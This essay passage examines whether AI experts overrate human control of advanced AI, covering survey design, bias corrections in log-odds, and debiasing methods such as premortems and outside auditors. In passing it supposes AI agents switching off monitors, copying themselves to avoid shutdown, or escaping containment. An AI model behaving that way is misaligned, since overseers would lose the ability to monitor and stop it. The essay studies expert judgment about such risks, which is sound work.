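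| b₃, knowledge | Experts who know more about AI safety are more confident | Confident people may have studied different material |
| b₄, employer | Company staff are more confident than others | Better information, loyalty, or confidence that led them to take the job |
| b₅, country | Experts in that country are more confident than those in the first | Different laws, or a different way of using percentages |

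The main test of the hypothesis is the value of b₁. If scores on the button task are measured in standard deviations and b₁ is 3, an expert who scores one standard deviation above average would put the chance of keeping control 3 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar expert with an average score.

Fitting the equation both with and without the illusion score would show whether the illusion could explain part of the gap between company staff and others. If b₄ is 8 points without the score and 5 points with it, the illusion might account for 3 of the 8 points. But the same drop would appear if people prone to the illusion were more likely to take jobs at AI companies, so this comparison can't show that working there causes the illusion.

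The equation also can't detect an error that all the experts share, because it compares them only with one another. If every expert overestimated human control by 20 points, b₀ would be 20 points too high and b₁ could still be zero. Researchers could detect a shared error only by checking the experts' forecasts of events that happen soon.

### How many experts?

The standard calculation for a correlation r, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, is

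n ≈ (2.80 / atanh r)² + 3

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is almost equal to r for small correlations. At Field's response rate of about 10%, researchers would need to invite ten times as many people as they want answers from:

| True correlation | Experts needed | Invitations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 | 1,940 |
| 0.1 | 783 | 7,830 |

Survey designers would be wise to plan for a correlation of 0.1, because most of the correlations between locus of control and people's views on risk or AI were below 0.2. A correlation of 0.1 is small but not trivial. If experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, experts one standard deviation higher in illusion of control would be, on average, 2.5 points more confident.

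Noisy measures increase the number of experts needed. If the button task has a reliability of 0.5 and the controllability judgment 0.8, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.13. To detect it, researchers would need about 490 experts and 4,900 invitations.

The scenario experiment would need even more people. Detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups, again with a standard deviation of 25, would take about 400 experts per group. Four groups would take 1,600 experts and 16,000 invitations. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take only a quarter as many.

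O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed even more people who had written AI papers, so a survey of AI researchers in general could reach these numbers. But a five-minute button task would deter some people, and far fewer people build safeguards for the most capable systems. The survey team could probably recruit enough of them only with their employers' help, and would need an agreement that the employers can't see individual answers or block publication.

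### Believing in control and wanting it

People may report high confidence in their own team without fully believing it. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters*, found that participants in a common kind of experiment overstated their beliefs by 18% to gain control. Motives other than money accounted for 68% of what researchers would normally have measured as overconfidence. An August 2019 draft gave 7% and 27% instead, so it matters which version a citation uses.

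The experiments used a payment method that should make honesty the best policy. A participant reports a probability p of having done well on a quiz, and a computer draws a random number x between 0 and 1. If x is no greater than p, the participant wins a prize for having done well. If x is greater than p, the participant wins the prize with probability x, whatever the quiz result. Now suppose that winning through one's own performance brings an extra pleasure worth a fraction c of the prize. For someone whose true belief is t, the expected value of reporting p is

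tp + (1 − p²)/2 + ctp

which is highest when p = (1 + c)t. If c is 0.18, a person who believes the chance is 50% will report 59%. The exaggeration costs very little, because the overall chance of winning the prize falls only from 62.5% to 62.1%.

Benoît and colleagues reduced the problem by having people choose between bets on their own performance in two different tasks, so they were betting on themselves either way. People then put their chance of being in the top half at 54% on average, compared with the correct 50%, according to a January 2020 draft with the same headline figures as the published article. Researchers could adapt this by asking engineers to choose between two bets on their own team, one on containing an AI agent and one on a task where the team's success rate is known.

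A flat fee would be simpler. Benoît and colleagues also found that people dislike betting on their own failure, so engineers might respond badly to a scheme that pays them when their company loses control of an agent. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that telling people about the incentives in one of the most advanced payment rules made their answers less truthful. The errors pulled answers towards the centre, where uncertain people's estimates also tend to fall, so researchers could easily mistake the errors for uncertainty.

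Without bets, experts could still exaggerate because they like the idea of being in control, so researchers should add the desire-for-control score to the equation. If b₁ then fell close to zero, the link between the button task and confidence about AI might reflect a desire for control rather than a false belief.

Tobias-Webb and colleagues prefer to measure the illusion by whether people will pay for useless control, because participants may give the ratings they think the researchers want. In their study, students guessed where an ace lay among 13 cards and could sometimes pay ten pence to move the winning zone, which did not improve their chances. About 64% paid at least once, and those who paid more often also gave higher ratings in the button task, with a correlation of 0.34. But people who enjoy control may pay for it without being mistaken about its effect, and on average the students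 said that moving the zone gave them little extra control. Ratings are also imperfect, but with them people report their beliefs directly.

### Why not make experts feel powerless?

Psychologists often try to change people's sense of control instead of measuring it. They might ask half of the participants to describe a time when they had no control, and the other half to describe a time when they had complete control. If the experts who recalled having no control were then less confident than the others that AI can be controlled, their sense of control would seem to influence their judgment.

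If AI experts became more worried after recalling a time they lacked control, the result would be hard to interpret, because a worse mood could be the reason. In *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024) examined over 1,000 written memories from earlier studies and found that memories of lacking control also tended to involve failure and unhappy endings. They then ran an experiment with 506 people, in which those who freely recalled lacking control ended up in a worse mood and found the task more tiring.

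Another version asks only for pleasant events that people did or did not control. It avoided the difference in negative emotions, but it also failed to change how much control people felt they had over their lives. Bukowski and colleagues also list several failed replications. In seven experiments, van Elk and Lodder found no sign that threatening people's sense of control increases magical thinking or belief in conspiracies. Hoogeveen and colleagues closely repeated an experiment on belief in a controlling God and found no effect. The scenarios proposed here avoid this difficulty because they change who controls the AI system without changing the expert's mood.

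### Comparing countries and hiding the purpose

The comparisons researchers can fairly make between countries depend on the questionnaire's form of measurement invariance. The weaker form, metric invariance, means that each statement is equally closely related to the trait in both countries, so researchers can fairly compare correlations. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which means that people with the same level of the trait also give the same answers on average. Nießen and colleagues established only metric invariance for their four statements in Britain and Germany. Researchers could therefore use the statements to test whether locus of control is related to confidence about AI in both countries, but not whether British experts have a more internal locus of control than German ones.

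The desire-for-control questionnaire may be less suitable. *To Accept One's Fate or Be Its Master* says the expected grouping of the questionnaire's statements fit the answers moderately well, but the main measure of fit was 0.75, below the usual minimum of 0.95. The controllability question also needs testing. Researchers should ask experts in each country to explain in their own words what "keep control" means, and rewrite the question if the explanations differ.

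Experts may also guess the survey's purpose. Many know about the illusion of control, and a useless button followed by questions about controlling AI would reveal what was being tested. They should answer the AI questions first and do the button task last, under a neutral description such as "a study of forecasting and learning". Ejova and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiment among questions about mood and enjoyment. An AI survey could add forecasts about chip prices and model releases, then ask people at the end what they thought the researchers were testing. The result would be doubtful if the effect appeared only in those who guessed correctly, or only in those who didn't. Researchers should tell everyone the real purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their answers.

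Anonymity also matters, because engineers who suspect that their managers will read their answers may rate their company's safeguards more highly. The January 2020 draft by Benoît and colleagues describes an experiment in which people rated themselves more highly if they also had to announce the rating in front of others.

### Which results would count for and against the hypothesis?

Researchers should publish their predictions before collecting answers, including the smallest effect they would consider important. Five percentage points would be a reasonable threshold.

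Two results together would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. The first is that experts think their own team's actions make at least 5 points more difference than an unnamed team's, on average across strong and weak safeguards. The second is that this gap is larger among experts who overrated their control over the light. The evidence would be stronger still if the same experts also underestimated containment failures by more than they underestimated other unwelcome events. General optimism or loyalty might explain one of these results, but probably not all of them.

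A gap close to zero would count against the hypothesis if the survey were large enough. With 400 experts in each group, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±3.5 points, so a result of zero would rule out a gap of 5 points. If b₁ were also close to zero in a sample of 800, and the button task had proved reliable, there would be little reason to think that a general tendency towards the illusion explains why some experts are more confident than others.

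Some results would support only part of the hypothesis. If experts favoured their own team but this preference was unrelated to their scores on the button task, they might be loyal, or they might have an illusion about their team that the task doesn't measure, which would fit Presson's results. If experts with higher scores were more confident but the forecasts were too pessimistic overall, the illusion would be affecting individual experts without making the group overconfident about the coming year's failures. For example, experts might give 48 possible failures an average probability of 30%, when only 5 of them go on to happen. Raising everyone's estimate of the danger would then make the forecasts less accurate.

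## If experts are biased, how far should their estimates be corrected?

If a survey found that AI experts have an illusion of control, anyone who relies on their estimates of the chance that humans keep control should lower those estimates, but perhaps by less than the word "bias" suggests. For example, if an expert gives humans a 95% chance of keeping control, and the illusion has nearly tripled the odds behind that figure, the corrected estimate is still about 87.5%. The bias would be a reason to give experts' confidence less weight, but not evidence that AI will escape control.

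### The debunking argument

A debunking argument attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. Applied to AI, it has three steps:

1. An expert is confident that humans can control advanced AI because of an illusion of control.
2. The illusion would have made the expert just as confident if AI were uncontrollable.
3. The expert's confidence is therefore no evidence that AI is controllable, and nobody should rely on it, including the expert.

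Naming a cause of a belief isn't enough to discredit it, because every belief has causes. Roger White's *You Just Believe That Because* (2010) gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's baby is a boy because they remember that the child is called Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. The same could be true when someone tells an engineer, "You only think AI is controllable because you work at an AI company." The job may have inflated the engineer's sense of influence, but it may also have given them two years of test results. Pointing to the cause of someone's confidence undermines it only if that cause has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.

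Even a completely successful debunking doesn't show that the belief is false. Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI is controllable, and then hears that an expert is confident it is. How far the policymaker should move depends on how likely the expert was to be confident in either case:

| Chance of a confident expert if AI is controllable | Chance of a confident expert if it isn't | Policymaker's new estimate |
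|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 82% |
| 90% | 60% | 69% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% |

In the last row, the illusion has made the expert's opinion worthless as evidence, so the policymaker stays at 60%. The policymaker would have a reason to go below 60% only if experts were more likely to be confident when AI is uncontrollable than when it is controllable.

### Should experts doubt their own reasoning?

In philosophy, higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable one's own thinking is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, which impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. It would be reckless for Aisha to head out over the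 ocean, even though her instruments still support her conclusion and her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has.

Some philosophers think Aisha should remain confident because her evidence supports her conclusion. Others think she should believe that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't show it. Sophie Horowitz objects that Aisha could then make ten such calculations, trust each answer, and conclude from her perfect record that the altitude never affected her. An AI expert could make the same mistake by deciding that every ambiguous incident had been under control, and then citing those decisions as a record of good judgment.

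Many philosophers would instead have Aisha set her calculation aside and ask how often pilots in her position are right, which gives 50%. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI experts, so how far to correct their estimates depends largely on what people should do without one. Katia Vavova and David Christensen distinguish two rules. Under a strict rule, people would give up any belief unless they have independent reason to trust their judgment. Nobody has a record of predicting whether humans can control AI far more capable than themselves, so optimists and pessimists would both have to give up their estimates. Under a milder rule, people would revise a belief only as far as they have independent reason to think they are mistaken.

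The milder rule is more useful because it doesn't lead to doubt about everything. Under this rule, the button experiments give AI experts a reason to check their reasoning, but only a weak reason to change their estimates, because nobody has shown that the error found in the laboratory affects those estimates.

### Judging arguments and judging people

Someone who can check an argument doesn't need to know whether the person making it is biased. As Christensen points out, Aisha's hypoxia gives no reason for doubt to someone who reads the same charts and dials on the ground. Suppose an engineer argues that a monitoring model will catch any AI agent that misbehaves. Useful evidence would include how many misbehaving agents the monitor caught in tests and whether an agent could switch it off. Neither fact would change if the engineer had an illusion of control. Likewise, Yampolskiy's argument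 that nobody has shown advanced AI to be controllable would be no weaker if he were a lifelong pessimist.

But experts have to use judgment to draw conclusions about more capable systems from tests on today's. Most policymakers can't check that judgment, so they have to decide how far to trust the expert, and evidence of bias matters to that decision.

Correcting for bias is also easy to abuse. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), Ballantyne notes that people often dismiss what others tell them by calling those others biased, and asks how often this can justify keeping one's own opinion in a disagreement. Both sides of the AI dispute can do this, since an optimist may have an illusion of control, and a pessimist may have spent years looking at failures or entered the field already worried. A policymaker who lowers an engineer's 95% estimate that AI can be controlled,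 because engineers might overrate control, should also raise a safety researcher's 40% estimate if there is equally good evidence that safety researchers overrate danger.

### Does a poor forecasting record show irrationality?

A record of bad forecasts seems like much better evidence of bias than a guess about someone's motives. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes calibration as a simple measure of unbiased judgment. If experts are right only 60% of the time when they say they are 80% confident, they seem irrationally overconfident.

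In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) objects that rational people are often badly calibrated too. He asked roughly 200 Americans which of two American cities had more people. They were 80% confident on average and right 68% of the time. On the hard questions, which fewer than three quarters of people got right, they were 75% confident and right 45% of the time. On the easy ones, they were 85% confident and right 92% of the time. Psychologists often take this pattern as a sign that people don't adjust enough for a question's difficulty.

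Dorst then simulated an ideal judge who knows the exact chance that each of many biased coins will land heads, and states that chance as her confidence. In rounds where she happened to be right only 60% of the time, her average confidence was 72.7%. She looked overconfident because some coins had landed the unlikely way, which she couldn't have foreseen. The people in his study did worse than this ideal judge, but a model of judges who are right on average and make random errors came close to their results. A model in which people reason well from sometimes misleading evidence also fitted, although Dorst thought of applying it only after seeing the data.

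In his view, poor calibration is good evidence of irrational overconfidence if two conditions hold. First, the person checking the forecasts must not know anything the forecasters did not that would make even rational answers likely to be wrong. Second, the answers must not tend to be right or wrong together, except to the extent that the forecasters' evidence was strong or weak overall.

In his example, someone is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, and 70% of them turn out to be right. Beforehand, the checker thought there was a 37.5% chance that this person was substantially overconfident, meaning that the evidence justified less than 75% confidence on average. If both conditions hold, the result raises that chance to 78%. But the same result lowers it to 22% if the checker also learns that the test was tricky enough that even a rational person's answers would be right ten percentage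 points less often than expected.

Judgments about highly capable AI probably fail the second condition. Dorst describes an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, from which someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. It is rational to give each toss a 60% chance of heads, yet either all ten will be heads or none will. Similarly, suppose a thousand experts give humans a 95% chance of keeping control of the same future system. Their estimates will all be on the right side of 50% or all on the wrong side, so the outcome would reveal little about how well they had reasoned.

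Forecasts of many separate failures at different companies would be better evidence, provided that researchers choose the events before anyone knows the outcomes.

His objection matters more for diagnosing a bias than for correcting an estimate. He accepts that calibration is a great guide to how wrong people have been and how they could do better. In one of his examples, Georgie gets most of her geography wrong because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. She isn't irrational, but anyone who uses her answers should discount them until she gets a new book. Similarly, if experts' forecasts kept understating failures, policymakers should correct them even if no expert had an illusion of control. They would still need to know the cause, because errors caused by bad luck probably won't recur, and errors about today's AI agents may not apply to very different systems.

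### A worked correction

If researchers did measure a bias, they couldn't sensibly subtract the same number of percentage points from everyone's estimate. Taking ten points from an estimate of 6% would give a negative probability. A common solution is to convert the probability p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Independent pieces of evidence add together on this scale. A bias then works like an imaginary piece of evidence, and the correction takes it away. For an expert who says 95%, with an assumed upward bias of 0.5, the calculation is

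ln(0.95 / 0.05) − 0.5 = 2.94 − 0.5 = 2.44

which converts back to about 92%. An assumed bias of 1.0 gives about 87.5%. The risk of losing control rises from 5% to 8% in the first case and to 12.5% in the second. The same two corrections have different effects on other estimates:

| Expert's estimate that humans keep control | After removing a bias of 0.5 | After removing a bias of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
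| 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 80% | 71% | 60% |
| 95% | 92% | 87.5% |
| 99% | 98.4% | 97.3% |

Correcting for bias barely changes a very confident expert's estimate that advanced AI can be controlled, but it multiplies the implied risk by a large factor. If the expert's estimate is 99%, a bias of 1.0 in log-odds means that the true risk is 2.7 times what the expert thought, although still below 3%. Biases of this size couldn't account for the widest disagreements among experts. Lowering an estimate from 95% to 50% would take a correction of 2.94, which means that the bias had multiplied the expert's odds by 19.

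The values 0.5 and 1.0 are only illustrations, but a survey could suggest one based on data. If experts gave their own team a 90% chance of containing an AI agent and gave an equally good team 85%, the gap would be 0.46 in log-odds. If they gave each of 48 possible failures a 10% chance and 12 (25%) happened, the gap would be 1.1. Both figures would come from forecasts about current systems over a year or so, and applying either to far more capable AI would be a guess.

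The average effect of 0.62 in Stefan and David's meta-analysis can't serve as the correction, even though it falls between 0.5 and 1.0, because it measures the difference between experimental groups, not how far estimates are from the truth. Multiplying it by about 1.8 converts it from standard deviations to log-odds, but this changes only the units. The effect also comes from tasks other than judging whether AI can be controlled, and *Individual differences in overconfidence* describes overconfidence as "highly task specific".

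Policymakers may not know the direction of the error, which could depend on how controllable AI really is. Suppose an expert says there is a 95% chance that AI can be controlled, and policymakers think the expert is equally likely to have an upward bias of 1.0 in log-odds, no bias, or a downward bias of 1.0. The corrected risks are 12.5%, 5% and 1.9%, which average about 6.5%. Doubt about the expert's reliability therefore raises the estimated risk a little here, even though both directions are equally likely, because correcting an upward bias adds 7.5 points and correcting a downward bias subtracts only about 3.

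### Caution without changing the estimate

If people overrate their control and release a dangerous system, they may never regain control, whereas underrating it would delay or prevent benefits such as new medicines. This difference in severity affects how confident people should be before they act. It does not change how likely either error is, so it is not a reason for experts to lower their estimates.

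Suppose releasing a system would bring benefits worth 10 if people keep control, and do damage worth 100 if they lose it. If the only alternative is never to release it, release is worthwhile when the chance of keeping control is above

100 / (100 + 10) = 91%

A correction changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across this threshold. If an expert's estimate is 95%, removing a bias of 0.5 lowers it to 92%, which is still above the threshold, but removing a bias of 1.0 lowers it to 87.5%, which is below.

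Waiting can be better still. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9, and that tests during the year would show for certain whether people could control the system. At a 92% chance of control, releasing it now is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2 on average, while waiting is worth 0.92 × 9 = 8.3. Even at 95%, waiting is worth 8.6 and releasing now only 4.5. This is a strong case for caution, and it doesn't require correcting the experts' estimates. Real tests would be less conclusive, however, and a delay could also do lasting harm if a less careful rival released its system first.

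Experts who lower their estimates out of caution can cause the same danger to be counted twice. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 92% chance that a system can be controlled but reports 85%, and a government then applies the 91% threshold, which already accounts for the harm a failure would do. The government will reject a release it would have approved at 92%, without knowing that the expert had already allowed for that harm. Experts should report what they believe and discuss the possible harm separately.

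The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes research by Albert Mannes and Don Moore in which more confident people adjusted their estimates less to the consequences of being wrong. When errors have consequences, giving an estimate is partly a decision. Someone who expects a 40-minute drive to the airport should allow an hour if missing the flight would be a disaster, even though they don't believe the drive will take that long. A person who is too sure of the 40 minutes will leave too late. AI experts who are too sure of their safeguards might similarly leave too little room for error, though Mannes and Moore did not study them.

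## What reduces errors in judging control?

Correcting an expert's estimate accurately requires knowing how large the bias is, so it would be better to reduce the error before the expert gives the estimate. The remedy with the best evidence is teaching people to compare what happens when they act with what happens when they don't. In Spanish schools, a 90-minute session on this clearly reduced false beliefs about cause and effect, and about half of the improvement remained six months later. Psychologists have tested most other remedies on judgments about things other than control, such as general knowledge or deadlines. No known study shows that any remedy makes AI experts better at judging control.

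### Comparing action with inaction

In *Illusions of causality* (2015), Matute, Blanco and colleagues argue that scientific thinking is the best safeguard against these illusions, but that it isn't intuitive and people have to learn it. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* describes how members of the same group had tried teaching it to 60 teenagers at a technology summer camp two years earlier. The instructors first fooled the teenagers, because people who think that only others are biased may not pay attention. They attached a small piece of ferrite to each teenager's wrist and claimed that it improved physical and mental performance. The teenagers solved mazes only while wearing it, so they had nothing to compare their results with. They also did exercises first without the ferrite and then with it, so practice alone could have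 improved the second attempt. The instructors then explained what a fair comparison requires, discussed what was wrong with these tests, and admitted that the ferrite did nothing.

Half of the teenagers did a computer task before the 80-minute workshop, and the other half did it afterwards. In the task, they played a doctor deciding which of 40 patients should get an invented medicine, and then rated how effective it was from 0 to 100. They did this once with a useless medicine, where 75% of patients recovered with or without it, and once with a medicine that raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%.

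| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the useless medicine | 61.7 | 30.6 |
| Average rating of the medicine that worked | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Share of patients given the useless medicine | 75% | 56% |

The trained teenagers rated the working medicine as highly as the others did, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. They also withheld the useless medicine more often, and so saw more patients recover without it. This explained only part of the improvement.

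According to *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, it is unclear whether the teenagers could apply the lesson elsewhere, because the workshop and the test were very similar. Later workshops for undergraduates also worked. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* reports that they helped even in tasks where people only watched and could not choose when to act.

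In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) tested a similar workshop in ordinary schools. They taught it to about half of the 287 pupils in a pilot study and half of the 1,668 in a larger one, while the rest attended a workshop on another scientific subject. Their test results imply that a randomly chosen trained pupil rated the useless medicine lower than a randomly chosen untrained pupil about 72% of the time in the pilot and 74% in the larger study, where 50% would mean no effect. The paper labels the effect sizes, 0.44 and 0.48, as *d*, but they match a different measure, the rank-biserial correlation, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.62 in Stefan and David's meta-analysis.

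Six months later, 353 pupils from ten of the 40 schools judged whether an injection made evil aliens harmless. Despite the unfamiliar story, trained pupils still gave the useless injection a lower rating about 63% of the time. They also recognised an effective injection as well as untrained pupils did.

AI developers could make the same comparison. Suppose 98% of an agent's runs end safely when a monitor is on, and 97% do when it is off. The monitor adds only one percentage point, even though a 98% safety rate sounds reassuring. Developers can test this only on existing systems, but for future ones they can ask what would happen without the safeguard. AI researchers already know why experiments need a comparison, so a lesson on it might help them less than it helped schoolchildren.

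The lesson could also make engineers too sceptical of safeguards against rare failures. Suppose a safeguard cuts the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 10,000. If engineers make 500 runs with it and 500 without, there is a 58% chance that they will see no failures in either set, and they might conclude that the safeguard does nothing. The pupils never faced this problem, because the effective treatments in their tests had large, obvious effects. Losing the illusion may also do other harm. *Reducing the causal illusion* notes that the illusion has been linked to less anxiety and to protection from learned helplessness. A team that feels helpless may stop looking for better safeguards.

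### Questioning one's own judgment

People tend to accept evidence that suits them and look for faults in the rest. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked students with strong opinions on the death penalty to evaluate two studies with opposite results. The students were less biased when told to ask whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had been the opposite, but not when told to be fair and unbiased. An engineer whose AI agent has just passed a containment test could likewise ask whether the same test would have seemed convincing if the agent had failed. This requires no feedback, but someone who can't think of a good objection may become more confident, and someone who thinks of a weak one may give it too much weight.

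A premortem, a method devised by Gary Klein, asks a team to imagine that its plan has already failed and to explain why. Treating failure as a fact makes people look for causes instead of defending the plan, and it makes it acceptable for junior staff to voice doubts. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had students evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence more than listing the plan's strengths and weaknesses did. This doesn't show that their judgments became more accurate, because the plan may have been good.

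Premortems also need no feedback, but they could easily overcorrect. John Carroll found in the 1970s that people who imagined a particular candidate winning the American presidential election then thought that candidate was more likely to win. A vivid story about an AI agent escaping might similarly make escape seem more likely, so experts should also imagine that the agent stayed within its limits and explain why it did.

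Another approach is to start from the record of similar cases. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found in 1994 that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, largely because they thought about their plans and not about how long earlier tasks had taken. The bias disappeared when the researchers had people connect their past experience with the prediction. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training, which included how to find comparable cases, made people 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained forecasters in each of four yearly tournaments on world politics.

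The method needs a record of past cases but not quick feedback on the new one, and it fails if the record is a poor guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that trends would continue. But many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. A record of well-behaved AI systems could be just as misleading if more capable ones behave differently.

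Training with scored feedback addresses overconfidence in general. In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave 12 people 11 sessions of 200 questions each and showed them how well their confidence had matched their results. Most of the improvement came after the first session, and it carried over to only some other tasks. This training can't work unless people learn the correct answers soon after responding. AI experts could practise on past tests of AI agents, but doing well on those would not show that they can judge far more capable systems. If the practice questions were unusually hard, experts might learn to lower their confidence too much.

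### Combining several experts

In one common procedure, the IDEA protocol, experts first give private estimates so that nobody just follows the most senior person. They then compare and discuss their estimates and reasons, and revise their answers privately before an organiser averages them. Discussion can reveal that two experts have read the question differently, and such differences are a serious problem with questions about "control".

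In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Discussion improved the estimates, and the group averages almost always beat individuals. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, taking the median forecast in the 2022 tournament also improved accuracy, by roughly one standard deviation.

Averaging experts' estimates reduces error because individual errors partly cancel. If nine experts make independent errors with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 6. But if all nine also overestimate control by 10 points, the average will still be 10 points too high. A panel drawn entirely from AI companies could therefore agree closely and be wrong. Averaging doesn't need quick feedback, though without it nobody will learn whether the panel was right. If the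 experts discuss their estimates, they could move too far towards a confident colleague who has no better evidence.

Organisers can use a method developed by Roger Cooke to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. For each question, experts give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. Over 20 questions, about 18 of a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the answer, and an expert with only 10 would get almost no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies. Cooke's method beat simple averaging in 32 of them when they scored it on the same questions they had used to set the weights, but its advantage shrank on questions they had held back.

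Cooke's method suits AI control less well, because it needs test questions that require the same skill as the real question. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought various long-term disasters were. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-term accuracy is limited evidence of whose long-term views to trust. Weights based on a few test questions could also give too much influence to an expert who was lucky.

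### Making opponents work together

The institute also tested whether long discussion would bring AI experts closer together. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

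| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Even the small movement was only partly due to the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. The study had no comparison group, and opinions about AI also shift without any intervention. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) tracked 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Over nine months, 26% of them moved by more than one level.

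The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an organisation like METR would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

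The sceptics and the worried participants disagreed partly about which historical record to start from. The sceptics relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI. This second question is close to a judgment about control, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not test anyone for an illusion of control.

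They published the study again as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Its result is typical of such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested trying again with people who work especially well together, or who meet in person. Working with an opponent doesn't require quick feedback, but agreement wouldn't prove accuracy. If the true risk were 20%, worried participants who moved from 25% to a compromise of 12% would become less accurate.

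In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Asking about each scenario separately helps distinguish experts who doubt that AI will become very capable from those who trust people to control it even if it does.

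### Reading and listening to arguments

Reading a few pages had even less effect than eight weeks of debate. In Field's experiment, AI experts rated nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again. The texts were an excerpt by Stuart Russell about the difficulty of making AI do what people want, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of AI in the near future, and a magazine article about preventing the malicious use of AI. The magazine article served as the comparison because it did not mention extinction. Participants became very slightly more concerned about AI risk, but the changes were not statistically significant.

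Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, Field would probably have missed any difference between two texts smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. The experiment suggests that a short text rarely changes an expert's mind greatly. It provides little evidence about debiasing, because the texts argued for a conclusion and did not teach a better way to judge control. Even if the texts had changed people's views, nobody could have known whether the new views were more accurate.

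A live event had more influence, mostly on newcomers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion of about an hour. The speaker was Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. People also became more confident in their answers, which is worrying after one hour of argument about such an uncertain question. A talk by an optimist that raised people's faith in human control by the same amount would be no better as a remedy.

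### Separating builders from judges

If involvement in a project creates an illusion of control, people who didn't build an AI system should be better judges of whether it can be controlled. Buehler, Griffin and Ross found some support for this in research on deadlines, where people were too optimistic about finishing their own tasks on time but not about other people finishing theirs. AI companies could therefore have outside auditors judge their safeguards.

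Auditors whom a company chooses and pays have a reason to be reassuring. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. It also corrected dishonest reporting, which is a different problem from experts sincerely overestimating control.

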